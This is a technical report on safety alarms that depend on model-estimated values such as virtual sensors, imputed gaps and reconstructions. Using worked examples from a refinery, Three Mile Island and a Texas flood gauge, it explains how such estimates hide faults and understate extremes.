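# Safety monitoring that relies on model-estimated data: how it fails and how to check it

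## Measured and estimated signals in safety monitoring

Safety monitoring is the continuous watching of a plant, vehicle, patient or other system for signs of danger. A monitor is the person or program that follows one or more signals and raises an alarm when they look dangerous. These signals traditionally come from instruments, but in many systems a model now estimates some of them from other data because an instrument failed, never existed or captured too little. Whether the monitor can be trusted then depends partly on those estimates. Estimated signals are used in chemical plants, engines, medical scanners and satellite records, and people who oversee AI systems rely on a version of them too.

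The sulfur recovery unit at an oil refinery in Priolo, Sicily, removes hydrogen sulfide, a toxic gas, from waste gas before release. Air burns part of the hydrogen sulfide to sulfur dioxide, and the two gases then react to form sulfur. Too little air leaves too much hydrogen sulfide in the outgoing "tail gas", and too much air leaves too much sulfur dioxide. An analyser measures both gases, and a control loop adjusts the air to keep the hydrogen sulfide minus twice the sulfur dioxide at zero. But the analyser was unreliable and was often removed for servicing. In *Soft Analysers for a Sulfur Recovery Unit*, Fortuna, Rizzo and colleagues (2002) built two small neural networks to replace it, each estimating one of the gases. The inputs are five flows of gas and air, none from the tail gas, each taken at the present minute and five, seven and nine minutes earlier. With these estimates, the refinery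 could keep the control loop running while the analyser was being serviced.

That paper concerns control, but the same problem can affect alarms. Suppose a program sounds an alarm when hydrogen sulfide in the tail gas exceeds a limit, and it reads whichever value the plant's data system supplies. While the analyser is offline for servicing, the system supplies the networks' estimate, so the displayed value keeps changing and the alarm program runs as before. If the catalyst in one of the reactors then starts to fail, less hydrogen sulfide reacts. The analyser would have registered a rise, but the networks' output stays the same because the five flows have not changed, and no alarm sounds.

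That silence is a miss, a dangerous event with no alarm. An alarm with no dangerous event is a false alarm. The analyser gives a measured value, which is a reading from an instrument that responds to the quantity itself. The networks produce an estimated value, which a model works out from other data. "Model" here covers anything from a plain average to a physics simulation.

Estimated values have different names in different fields. A virtual sensor, or soft sensor, is a model that continuously estimates one quantity from other sensors, as at Priolo. Imputation fills a gap in a record with an estimated value, sometimes a very crude one. When a detector in a network fails, downstream software still requires a value for it. According to *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* (2026), the standard fallback is a statistic from past data, typically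 that channel's mean. A reconstruction is an image or signal that a model builds from incomplete or noisy measurements, such as a CT scan made from fewer X-ray views than usual.

### Substitute, baseline and override

A safety monitor can use the same model as a substitute, a baseline or an override, and the risk depends at least as much on how the model is used as on the model itself. A substitute fills in for a missing measurement, as at Priolo. A baseline describes normal behaviour, and the monitor compares incoming measurements with it. An override replaces a measurement with the model's value even though the instrument is still reporting.

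Nuclear engineers have worked on baselines for decades under the name of online monitoring. *Uncertainty Quantification Techniques for Sensor Calibration Monitoring in Nuclear Power Plants* (Ramuhalli, Lin and colleagues, 2013) describes the usual arrangement, in which a model of the plant estimates what a group of related sensors should read. If a reading differs from its estimate, diagnostic routines try to determine whether the sensor or the process has changed. The reactor company Westinghouse (2025) presents this comparison as the more advanced alternative to checking that a reading is within a reasonable range.

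Overrides are often added as a convenience feature. The patent *Virtual continuous emission monitoring system with sensor validation* covers a neural network that substitutes for the gas analyser on a smokestack, and a validation network that identifies faulty input sensors and overrides their readings with its own estimates. The emissions figure can therefore be an estimate computed from other estimates.

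Suppose a model predicts a bearing's temperature from load, speed and air temperature, and the alarm limit is 90 °C. The model gives 70 °C. Then lubrication fails, and the bearing heats to 95 °C while load, speed and air temperature stay the same. The model still gives 70 °C, so the alarm would go off only if it used a measured temperature.

- As a substitute, the model gives the monitor 70 °C, and the monitor misses the fault.
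- As a baseline, it gives the monitor a gap of 25 degrees to explain. The gap was already 12 degrees when the bearing had reached only 82 °C, well under the alarm limit.
- As an override, it treats a reading 25 degrees from the expected value as a broken sensor, discards the 95 and passes on 70.

The model is equally wrong about the bearing in all three cases. When its estimate serves as a baseline, the error helps reveal the fault, because the less the estimate follows the fault, the wider the gap between the expected and measured values. When the estimate is a substitute for a missing reading, the same error causes the system to miss the fault. An override is arguably worse than a substitute, because the system had the correct reading and discarded it.

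A gap between a measurement and its predicted baseline does not show what caused the disagreement. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) describes a case in which one bad intake-pressure reading spoils the predictions for air flow, exhaust-gas recirculation and nitrogen oxide, because all three models use pressure as an input. The prediction errors for those three sensors can grow even when the sensors are working correctly. To find the fault, the paper replaces each suspect reading in turn with an estimate and checks whether a separate relationship among the measurements then holds more closely.

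A prediction of normal behaviour can also include the fault it is meant to reveal. Niggemann, Ehrhardt and Diedrich (2026), in *Reconstruction-Based Diagnosis through Gödel-Regularized Virtual Observability*, train a network on fault-free data, run it forward from a past point without new measurements, and compare the result with the plant's current values. They caution that the fault may already be present at the starting point. Their method also uses virtual sensors for components that have no instrument, so for those components both sides of the comparison come from a model. Fault-free data may not be enough to determine what such a sensor should report, because a shifted or rescaled estimate of pump performance can predict the measured flows just as well as the right one. Niggemann and colleagues therefore add physical rules to training, such as that higher pump performance should not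 reduce downstream flow when everything else stays fixed. False alarms remain a problem, and in their simulated networks of 120 components, around two in five fault-free recordings still produced a symptom.

### The objection that every measurement involves a model

A thermocouple, the most common industrial thermometer, produces a small voltage, which a formula converts into degrees. NIST, the US standards agency, publishes the reference functions for this conversion. The formula also needs the temperature at the far end of the wires. A sceptic could therefore argue that there is no real distinction between measured and estimated values, because if a formula with two inputs counts as a measurement, a neural network with twenty should too.

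The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes "model-based" accounts of measurement, which separate an instrument's indication, such as the digits on a display, from the measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication requires assumptions about the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration. Even a length measured with a rod must be corrected for the rod's expansion in the heat. Lusk (2016), in *Computer simulation and the features of novel empirical data*, argues that if simulation results can never be empirical because simulations do not touch their targets, the same is true of many ordinary measurements, such as inferring temperature from the height of a mercury column or a tree's age from its rings.

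Using a formula does not distinguish the Priolo networks from the thermocouple, which uses one too, and the networks' output does carry information about the tail gas, because the networks take measured flows as input. But Lusk also holds that data need a causal connection to the system they describe, and that contact alone is not enough. A device that printed random numbers whenever it got wet would be in contact with a lake but reveal nothing about the lake's depth. A safety monitor needs values that change when the quantity they represent changes.

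We can therefore test a signal without settling what a measurement is, by asking **whether its value would change if the quantity changed and the model's other inputs did not**. A thermocouple's reading would change, because heating the tip changes the voltage even if the temperature at the far end of the wires and the constants in the formula stay the same. At Priolo, the model's only inputs are five flows, so if the hydrogen sulfide doubled while the flows stayed the same, the estimate would not change.

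The idea behind the test has precedents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports J. D. Trout's argument that an ammeter is reliable because its readings would differ if the current in the wire were different. JCGM's official vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, contains a similar idea. Its entry *3.8 sensor* defines a sensor as the element of a measuring system that is "directly affected" by whatever carries the quantity being measured. Examples include the rotor of a flow meter and the float of a level gauge.

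A value that fails the test can still be accurate. In normal operation, a good virtual sensor may be more accurate than a noisy physical instrument. But it misses events that change the quantity without changing its inputs, and how much that matters depends on what the monitor is meant to detect. Physical instruments can also fail the test, as a thermocouple does when it is stuck at its last value.

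### Borderline cases

Many real signals mix measurement and estimation, and a little algebra helps to place them. Let $m$ be the instrument's reading, $f$ the model's estimate and $v$ the value that the monitor sees:

$$v = f + k\,(m - f)$$

With $k = 1$ the monitor receives the reading, and with $k = 0$ it receives the estimate. For values in between, if the quantity changes by $d$ and the model's inputs do not reflect the change, $v$ changes by $kd$. If the bearing's signal were a blend with $k = 0.2$, the 25-degree rise would appear as a 5-degree rise, to 75 °C. The blend passes the test, but the change is too small to trigger an alarm set at 90 °C. An override makes $k$ depend on the gap between the reading and the estimate, with $k = 1$ when they are close and $k = 0$ when they are far apart. It therefore transmits small deviations and suppresses large ones, which is undesirable in a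 safety signal.

A smoothed reading has the same form, with the previous smoothed value in place of $f$. If a sensor takes one reading a second and each new reading has a weight of 0.1, then after a sudden rise of 20 degrees the smoothed signal rises 2 degrees in one second, 13 in ten and 18 in twenty-two. A smoothed reading is therefore a measured value with a delay. The delay hardly matters for a slow process, but a 20-degree spike that lasts one second never shows as more than 2 degrees.

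A reading held over from the last second fails the test until a fresh reading arrives. The error cannot exceed the amount the quantity can change during the hold. If the bearing can heat by at most half a degree per second, a one-second hold is out by at most half a degree, and treating it as measured is harmless. After a minute it could be out by 30 degrees, and by then the held value is an imputation, even if it isn't labelled as one.

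Some instruments' signals are hard to classify as measured or estimated because the instruments work entirely by inference. One common type of flow meter puts a plate with a hole in the pipe and infers the flow from the pressure drop across it. Whether its reading is a measurement depends on whether the pressure drop counts as part of the instrument or as an "other input". A sensible rule, used by metrologists, is that the instrument includes whatever the quantity acts on directly. Flow acts directly on the pressure at the plate, so the meter measures flow. A pump's condition affects a flow reading at the other end of the plant only through valves, branches and possible leaks, so a virtual sensor that uses that reading estimates the pump's condition.

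### Why plants use estimates

An estimate should be compared with what the monitor would have without it, which is sometimes no signal at all. In those cases, the estimate adds a signal without replacing an existing one. For example, the rotor of a hydroelectric generator degrades faster when it runs too hot, but rotation and electrical safety make it hard to fit a thermometer. *Modular Foundation Models for Time-Series Perception in Digital Twins* (2026) describes a virtual sensor that estimates the rotor's temperature from data the generator's monitoring system already records. *From Physics to Machine Learning and Back* (Fink, Nejjar and colleagues, 2025), a review of machine-health monitoring, lists similar cases: the windings inside electric motors, the charge left in a battery, and strain at points on a bridge where no gauge fits.

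Speed is a related reason to use estimates. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) points out that process plants often cannot measure a concentration or a yield continuously, and that sampling, laboratory work and retraining can take hours or days. An estimate is available sooner, and the laboratory result later provides a check on it. Until then, a biased estimate can affect control and alarms.

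A CT scanner can collect more complete data by exposing the patient to more radiation. Using fewer or weaker X-rays lowers the dose but produces sparser or noisier data, from which a model then reconstructs the image. The lower dose is a real medical benefit for someone who needs repeated scans, but it has to be weighed against whatever the scan fails to record.

Continuity was a good reason to use the networks at Priolo, because the refinery's previous fallback was a statistical estimate that engineers computed offline, which was useless for control. For nuclear plants, *Virtual sensors for robust on-line monitoring (OLM) and diagnostics* (2017) proposes a virtual sensor that temporarily replaces a faulty one, with error bounds, so the plant can postpone recalibration and avoid an expensive unscheduled shutdown. There is also a safety argument for calibrating less often. Ramuhalli and colleagues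 cite reviews of nearly 40 years of plant records in which more than 90 percent of transmitters stayed within their calibration limits over a whole fuel cycle, while technicians occasionally damaged good ones with pressure surges or left valves in the wrong position. That argument supports using the model as a baseline to identify sensors that need attention, but not running for long on a substitute.

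Cost is the most common reason to estimate a signal instead of measuring it. For a safety signal it is also the weakest reason, because the instrument exists and someone has decided not to buy it. The saving can still be worthwhile if it lets a plant monitor many points when it could afford instruments at only a few. But the estimates still depend on hardware. Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reliable Virtual Sensing* that virtual sensors take physical sensors as inputs and inherit their failures, and every model they tested did worse than a constant guess under at least one simulated sensor fault. If a plant replaces an analyser with a model that uses five flow measurements, it has one less instrument to maintain, but a fault in any of the five flow meters can now corrupt the reading.

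## Finding which signals are estimates and why the measurement is missing

An alarm program usually looks up a value by its name in the plant's data system, and the name identifies the quantity but not where the value came from. To find the estimates, someone has to trace each alarm back to its instruments.

### Tracing an alarm back to its instruments

The trace starts at the alarm and works backwards:

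1. List every value that the alarm rule uses, including any that only switch the alarm on or off.
2. For each value, find the device or program that produces it. If it is a device, find out what physically acts on its sensing element.
3. If it is a program, mark that a model enters here, list the program's own inputs and repeat step 2 for each of them. Filters, held values and default values count as models.
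4. At every link, find out what the system passes on when an input is missing. Some models run only then, so a diagram of normal operation may leave them out.
5. Check whether each value carries a provenance flag, a stored label that tells users whether the value is measured or estimated, and how. Then check that the flag is still attached after storage and averaging, and when the value reaches the alarm and the operator's screen.

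For the hypothetical hydrogen sulfide alarm at Priolo, the trace would end at the analyser when it is working and at the five flow meters when it is being serviced. Because diagrams go out of date, the most reliable way to check steps 4 and 5 is to disconnect the instrument during planned maintenance and watch what the alarm program and the screen do.

### The valve lamp at Three Mile Island

Step 2 would have exposed a misleading lamp in the control room of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The lamp was for a relief valve at the top of the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure. On 28 March 1979 the pressure rose and the valve opened, as it should. When the pressure dropped, the valve failed to close, and cooling water escaped through it for over two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the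 lamp showed only that a signal to close had been sent to the valve. The operators took the lamp to mean that the valve had closed and "did not heed other indications".

Emergency pumps had meanwhile started automatically. The operators were used to keeping the pressurizer's water at a set level and feared that the system was filling up completely, so they cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was out of the water for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that full flow would have prevented this even with the valve stuck open, so the lamp was only one of several causes. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

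The plant had added the lamp after the same valve stuck open a year earlier, according to the President's Commission. Presumably the lamp was meant to help operators notice if this happened again, but it could not do so. In this report's terms, it gave an estimated value from a model that assumes the valve is always in the last commanded position. That assumption is almost always right, but it fails when the valve jams. The lamp also fails the test in the previous section, because the valve's position can differ while the command stays the same. A switch moved by the valve itself would pass that test.

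### How provenance flags get lost

Plants usually keep their readings in an archive called a historian. The OPC Foundation, an industry body, publishes OPC UA, a standard for exchanging such data that attaches a status code to each value. *Aggregates StatusCodes* explains that averaged data need extra labels because users have to know whether a result was interpolated and whether all its inputs were good. The foundation therefore defines bits that mark a value as raw, interpolated or calculated, and another that marks a calculated value as "partial" if it does not cover a complete interval.

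These labels can mislead from the start, because they describe what the archive did with a value, not how the value was produced. If a virtual sensor writes its estimate under the analyser's name with a good status, the archive cannot detect this and will return the estimate as raw, so the program that makes the estimate has to flag it.

Storing a value can then remove the flag that marks it as an estimate. In an older OPC format, documented in MathWorks' *OPC HDA Quality Values*, the quality label is a 32-bit number. The upper 16 bits show whether the value is raw, interpolated or calculated, and the lower 16 hold the ordinary good or bad status. If a database keeps only the lower half, a good reading and a good interpolated value look identical. Software that keeps the value but drops the whole label loses the good or bad status too. According to iTeh Standards' *OPC Unified Architecture*,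 a catalogue entry for the averaging standard, the standard's third edition removed the value zero from results with a bad status. A program that ignored the status could have taken that zero for a reading, which on a toxic gas monitor would indicate that no gas was present.

**Averaging** loses more information. An average is labeled "calculated" whether it comes from readings or estimates. Under the OPC Foundation's standard, its status depends on two thresholds. The average is bad if the share of bad data reaches one threshold, good if the share of good data reaches the other, and uncertain otherwise. Both thresholds are 100 percent by default, so an hour with one minute missing gets the same "uncertain" label as an hour with 59 minutes missing. If an engineer lowers the threshold for good data to 50 percent to reduce the number of uncertain hours, an hour with a 25-minute gap becomes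 good. The standard also offers separate outputs for the percentage of good data and the worst status in the interval, but the user must request them.

A gap in the measurements may not show on the operator's display. AVEVA's *Historical data reads* (2026), the documentation for a widely used historian, describes an "interpolative" read that returns an estimated value between recorded ones. If a trend chart requests one such value a minute, it can draw a straight line across an outage. Hydrogen sulfide could have risen and fallen during the outage without appearing on the chart. After the last reading, the OPC default is to hold the last value constant, which looks like a steady process.

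A display can keep measured and estimated values separate. *TSGuard* (Hocine, Abboura and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for sensor streams that stores incoming, validated and imputed values and lets operators switch between observed and imputed ones. In its motivating example, a temperature sensor jumps to 74 °C, perhaps because of a wildfire, just before a nearby sensor stops reporting. A simple imputation method fills the gap with a typical recent value, 22 °C. An operator who sees 74 °C next to 22 °C may well suspect a broken sensor, but would have more reason to suspect a fire if the display showed that the second reading was missing.

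Programs also benefit from flags. The highway study *Latent Channel Completion for Forecasting in Sensor Networks with Failed Detectors* trained a traffic forecaster to use a list of the detectors that had stopped reporting, then withheld the list from the same trained model. With half the detectors out, its errors rose by 31 to 38 percent on three Californian networks. The study scored only forecasts for working detectors, so the unflagged substitutes had made even those forecasts worse. The gain applies to software built to use the list, and the list would omit a detector that is stuck but still transmitting.

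### Three reasons for a gap

Once the trace has found an imputed value, the next step is to ask why the measurement is missing. Statisticians distinguish three classes of missing data. Let $X$ be the complete data, including the values nobody recorded, and let $M$ be the pattern of gaps. Fan (2026), in *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation*, gives the usual definitions:

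- Missing completely at random: $P(M \mid X) = P(M)$. The chance of a gap has nothing to do with any of the values.
- Missing at random: $P(M \mid X) = P(M \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. The chance of a gap depends only on values that someone did record.
- Missing not at random: the chance of a gap depends on the missing values themselves, even after taking the recorded ones into account.

van Buuren, in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, illustrates data missing completely at random with a weighing scale whose batteries have run out. University of Groningen's *Missing data* (2018), a set of teaching slides, has a medical example, in which bad weather keeps some patients away from a February blood-pressure check. The patients who did attend are then a fair sample of everyone, and filling the gaps from their readings introduces no bias. But that holds only if the weather is unrelated to blood pressure,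 and cold weather tends to raise it. Fan calls the assumption strong and often unrealistic.

In the Groningen example of data missing at random, patients whose blood pressure was not high in January skip the February check. The February average is then too high, because mostly patients with high blood pressure came. A model that also uses the January readings can correct for this, since among patients with the same January reading, those who stayed away are no different from those who came. The term "at random" is misleading because the gaps follow a clear pattern, and the model can correct for them only because someone recorded what the pattern depends on. A gas detector that often drops out when its supply voltage is low is a similar case if the plant logs the voltage. If the plant doesn't log it, and whatever lowers the voltage also causes leaks, the readings are missing not at random.

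A flood in Texas on 4 July 2025 shows the danger of data missing not at random. The Guadalupe River at Hunt reached flood stage at 3:00 a.m. *Revisiting Discharge Envelope Curves* (Bose, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gauge there failed at 5:10 a.m., when it read 37.52 feet and the water was still rising almost linearly. That day USGS (2025), the federal agency that operates the gauge, listed it as the only one in the area not reporting. The river's height had probably caused the gap in its own record. Investigators had to estimate the peak flow from high-water marks. Their estimate was 8,892 cubic metres a second, which Bose and colleagues consider a likely lower bound.

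Readers can easily mistake such a gap for a measurement. The US National Weather Service's *Monthly Hydrologic and Flood Stage Report* (Morris, 2025) gives the river's crest as 37.52 feet at 5:10 a.m., with the note "gage destroyed" on the next line. The stated maximum is only the last value recorded before the gage failed. A database query for the highest reading would return the same number, probably without the note.

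What happened at Hunt has also happened elsewhere. USGS's *equipment repair and replacement* reports that 192 river gauges in Texas, Florida, Puerto Rico and the Virgin Islands were damaged or destroyed around the time of the 2017 hurricanes. Storm clouds also hide flooded ground from some satellites. An instrument can also survive but fail to record the values that matter. At Three Mile Island, several instruments went off-scale because they were not designed to monitor an accident.

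Fan says the common patterns of missing data in chemical plants, which include sensor breakdowns, process shutdowns and instruments that sample at different rates, are typically not at random. This claim seems too broad for sampling rates, since a laboratory test every eight hours leaves the same gaps whatever the concentration is. Breakdowns and shutdowns deserve more suspicion, because heat, pressure and corrosion can damage the process and the sensor together.

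The record alone is not enough to determine which class a gap belongs to, because the values needed to decide are missing. The evidence has to come from other sources, such as maintenance logs, supply voltages, neighbouring instruments or a later inspection.

### The gap as evidence

A small example shows how much a gap can reveal. Suppose dangerous events fill 1 percent of hours, and a sensor reports in 99 percent of normal hours but only 50 percent of event hours. Over 10,000 hours, the counts are:

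| | Sensor reports | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event hours | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Normal hours | 9,801 | 99 | 9,900 |
| All hours | 9,851 | 149 | 10,000 |

Of the 149 gaps, 50 fall in event hours, so the chance of an event during a gap is 34 percent. Among hours with a reading it is 50 in 9,851, or about 0.5 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same result directly:

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{gap}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.50}{0.01 \times 0.50 + 0.99 \times 0.01} \approx 0.34$$

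Before anyone looks at a single reading, the gap has raised the chance of an event from 1 percent to 34 percent.

Suppose a model fills the gaps. It learns from the 9,851 hours with readings, where events are very rare, and it has no other input that responds to an event. Say the gas concentration is 20 parts per million in a normal hour and 100 in an event hour, and the alarm limit is 50. The average reading in the training data is 20.4, so the model fills every gap with about 20.4. The monitor misses all 50 events that fall in gaps, which is half of the total.

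Correcting the model does not solve the problem. Even if the model accounted for events occurring in a third of the gaps, its best average guess would be 20 + 0.34 × 80, or about 47 parts per million, which is still too low to trigger the alarm. In this example the concentration is either 20 or 100, and a single filled-in number cannot express a one-in-three chance of 100. The monitor should therefore receive missing readings marked as missing and have a separate rule for handling them. If an estimate is useful for other purposes, it can be sent too, flagged as an estimate.

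Raising an alarm on every gap would catch the 50 hidden events but also cause 99 false alarms, about one every four days. That rate may be acceptable for a toxic gas but too high for a minor fault, where a gap could instead prompt a second measurement. Hocine and colleagues use a system that responds in stages. It first waits, then fills the gap once the delay passes a set limit, and raises a stronger alert if nearby sensors are also unavailable.

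Better maintenance records make an unexplained gap more informative. Suppose the log explains 80 of the 99 gaps in normal hours and none of those in event hours. Of the 69 gaps left unexplained, 50 (72 percent) occur during events. A less reliable sensor makes gaps less informative. If it reported in only 90 percent of normal hours, there would be 990 normal gaps, and the chance of an event during a gap would fall to about 5 percent.

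A measurement can also be missing because nothing was wrong. In another of the Groningen examples, the clinic records blood pressure only when it is too high, so a missing value means the pressure was acceptable. Filling it with the average of the recorded values would produce a false alarm.

In a real plant, the hardest number to obtain is the 50 percent, the share of event hours in which the sensor still reports. It can't be calculated from the sensor's archive alone, because an event that stopped the sensor from reporting appears there only as a gap. Someone has to compare the gaps with an independent record of events, such as incident reports, repair records or, for a river, high-water marks.

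## Working out what an estimate can reveal

Once an engineer knows which signals are estimates and why the measurements are missing, the next step is to work out which dangerous events those estimates could reveal. Much of this can be done with pen and paper, because three limits apply to every model, however good. First, a model cannot distinguish two states that give it the same inputs. Second, processing the inputs adds no information about the present case. Third, an estimate that is right on average varies less than the truth, so it understates extremes.

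### Differences that leave the measurements unchanged

Suppose two tanks share one sensor, which measures only their combined contents and reads 10. The alarm program needs a value for each tank, so a model estimates 5 and 5 because the tanks have always filled about equally. But a valve has stuck, and the tanks hold 9 and 1. The alarm limit for each tank is 8, so the alarm should go off for the first tank, but it doesn't.

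Comparing the estimates with the sensor would not reveal the error, because 5 + 5 and 9 + 1 both make 10. If the tanks hold $a$ and $b$, moving any amount $t$ from one to the other leaves the reading unchanged:

$$(a + t) + (b - t) = a + b$$

The null space is the set of changes that leave every measurement the same. Here it contains every pair $(t, -t)$. For a linear system with measurement matrix $H$, it is the set of all $n$ for which $Hn = 0$, so that $H(x + n) = Hx$.

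The true state is the sum of two parts, $(9, 1) = (5, 5) + (4, -4)$. The sensor determines $(5, 5)$, but $(4, -4)$ lies in the null space. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split medical scans the same way and use the split to draw hallucination maps, which the section on medical images covers. The null-space part of an estimate has to come from the prior, which is what the model assumes before it receives the current data and has usually learned from past cases.

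A thousand more readings of the total would measure it more precisely but leave the split between the tanks as uncertain as before. A level sensor in either tank would determine the split. But a second sensor is of little use if it measures almost the same thing as the sensor for the total. If it reads $a + 1.01b$, it gives 10.01 for the true state and 10.05 for the model's, and noise of 0.1 would hide the 0.04 difference. Bhadra and colleagues therefore include such weakly measured differences in a "generalized" null space.

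A better model does not solve the problem. Suppose engineers retrain it on data from stuck valves, and it reports 9 and 1 whenever the total is 10. It is right today, but it will give a false alarm on the next ordinary day with a total of 10. *The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this for image reconstruction. Any method that recovers a detail in the null space will also add that detail to an image that lacks it. In one of the paper's experiments, a network reconstructed brain images from a fifth of the full MRI data. It accurately recovered a Mickey Mouse figure that the researchers had added to one image, but the figure also appeared in the reconstruction after they had removed it from the image.

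That is a hallucination, a plausible error in a model's output. Outside knowledge can sometimes prevent it. If the second tank always holds 1 unit, a total of 10 means that the first holds 9. Gottschling and colleagues show that methods that don't hallucinate exist if the designer knows what class of images to expect. But the faults that a safety monitor looks for tend to break such rules, as the stuck valve broke the rule that the tanks fill equally.

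### Processing adds no information about the present case

Let $X$ be the true state, $Y$ the model's inputs and $Z$ the estimate. The model computes $Z$ from $Y$, so the true state can affect the estimate only through the inputs. The data-processing inequality states that in such a chain

$$I(X; Y) \ge I(X; Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

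This is easy to check for alarms. Someone who has the inputs can compute the estimate $Z$ and apply any rule that uses it, such as "sound the alarm if $Z$ exceeds 8". The best rule for the inputs must therefore be at least as good as the best rule for the estimate. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2025) gives a formal proof for sorting cases into two classes, such as "dangerous" and "safe". The best possible classifier makes no more errors on the raw data than on any processed version.

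A larger network at the Priolo refinery would be no better at detecting the failing catalyst, because the five flows contain no information about it. Another input might help, such as the temperature rise across the reactor, since the reaction gives off heat.

Engineers still filter and denoise signals before classifying them, and it often works. Turgeman and Tirer explain that the inequality applies to the best possible rule, while a real classifier has to learn from a limited number of examples. They analyse a simple classifier that assigns each case to the nearer of two class averages. Suppose the data has 1,000 dimensions, each class has ten training examples, and even the best possible classifier would be wrong 2.3 percent of the time. Their formula then gives an error rate of about 30 percent. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions first, while keeping the difference between the classes,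 lowers the error rate to about 10 percent. Engineers can learn that reduction from unlabelled samples of other cases, so the improvement comes from prior knowledge.

Prior knowledge is valuable, but it comes from other cases. Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, write in *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) that no processing can recover diagnostic details the device did not measure. A model may compensate for the missing data with a prior that is not specific to the patient. From past scans, it could learn that 2 percent of patients have a small lesion in a given region, but not whether this patient has one.

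Before any testing, it therefore helps to list the dangerous events that the alarm is meant to catch. The list should show which inputs would change in each event, and by how much compared with their normal variation. If no input would change, the model cannot detect the event, however accurate it is on average.

### Why the best average estimate understates extremes

Usually the inputs carry some information about the danger, but not all of it. Imagine collecting every moment at which the inputs had the same values. The true quantity $X$ would still vary within that group, because it also depends on things the inputs do not record. A model that aims for the smallest average squared error should report the group's average, since squared error is smallest at the mean. Call that average $M$ and the remainder $R$, so that $X = M + R$. Within each group $R$ averages zero, so it is uncorrelated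 with $M$, and the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{Var}(M) + \operatorname{Var}(R)$$

This is the law of total variance. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) illustrates it with stars. Luminosity explains part of the variation in mass, and the rest is the spread of masses among stars of equal luminosity. Because $\operatorname{Var}(R)$ cannot be negative, the best average estimate cannot vary more than the true value, and it varies less unless the inputs determine the true value exactly.

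Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, calculate how much this shrinks the extremes in ordinary least-squares regression. Among cases with the same true value, the average estimate's distance from the overall mean equals the true value's distance multiplied by the share of variance that the model explains. If the model explains 80 percent of the variance, cases with a true value 3 standard deviations above the mean have an average estimate only 2.4 standard deviations above it.

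The same estimates are unbiased if we group the cases by estimate instead of by true value. When the model estimates 2.4, the true value averages 2.4. Most accuracy tests check this. But a safety monitor has to work when the true value is 3, and the model's estimates are then too low on average.

Weather forecasting has the same problem. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) explains that small uncertainties about today's atmosphere grow into a range of plausible futures. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of those futures, which flattens local peaks. Even a perfect forecast of that average would underpredict the cases that turned out to be extreme, so underprediction alone does not show that a model is badly built.

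### Choosing an alarm threshold for an average estimate

Suppose the true quantity is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is dangerous above 3. It exceeds 3 in 1,350 of every million readings. The model explains 80 percent of the variance, so $M$ has variance 0.8 and $R$ has variance 0.2. Assume that $M$ and $R$ are both normal and that the model is perfect in the sense above, always reporting the correct average.

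The alarm is still set at 3, so it goes off only when the estimate exceeds 3. The estimate's standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$, which puts 3 at $3/0.894 = 3.35$ standard deviations above the mean, and the estimate exceeds it only about 400 times in a million.

To find how many real events it catches, fix the true value at $x$. The estimate then averages $0.8x$, with variance $0.8 - 0.8^2 = 0.16$ and standard deviation 0.4. With an alarm threshold $c$, the chance of catching the event is

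$$P(M > c \mid X = x) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8x - c}{0.4}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable is below $z$. For $c = 3$ this is 7 percent when the truth is exactly 3, 31 percent at 3.5 and 69 percent at 4. Averaging over all true values above 3, with density $\varphi(x)$, gives

$$\frac{1}{P(X > 3)}\int_3^\infty \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.8x - 3}{0.4}\right)\varphi(x)\,dx \approx 0.20$$

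A model that explains 80 percent of the variance therefore catches only 20 percent of the dangerous readings.

Lowering the threshold to 2.0 raises the chance of catching an event at exactly 3 to $\Phi(1)$, or 84 percent, and the average chance across all events to 92 percent. But the estimate then exceeds the threshold in 1.27 percent of readings, nearly ten times as often as real events occur. With one independent reading an hour, an alarm would sound about every three days, and a true alarm about once a month.

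The table gives the expected results for a million readings, with counts rounded to the nearest ten. It includes two other thresholds and, for comparison, a "realistic draw", which the next subsection explains.

| Signal and alarm threshold | Alarms | True alarms | Events caught | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 3.0 | 400 | 270 | 20% | 68% |
| Average, 2.68 | 1,350 | 590 | 44% | 44% |
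| Average, 2.4 | 3,650 | 930 | 69% | 25% |
| Average, 2.0 | 12,670 | 1,240 | 92% | 10% |
| Realistic draw, 3.0 | 1,350 | 370 | 28% | 28% |

Lee and Chen's shrinkage factor suggests the threshold of 2.4. Dividing every estimate by 0.8 would make the average estimate correct at a true value of 3, and an alarm at 3 on the rescaled estimates is the same as an alarm at 2.4 on the originals. Rescaling moves the threshold but cannot separate events from ordinary readings any better; only inputs that explain more of the variance can.

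### An average or a single realistic draw

Some models are designed to produce output that looks like a real measurement. In the example, such a model would add random variation back, reporting $D = M + R'$, where $R'$ has the same distribution as $R$ but is independent of it. This is a draw from the posterior, the distribution of possible true values given the inputs. The reported signal varies as much as the true signal and exceeds 3 just as often, so a plot of it would look normal.

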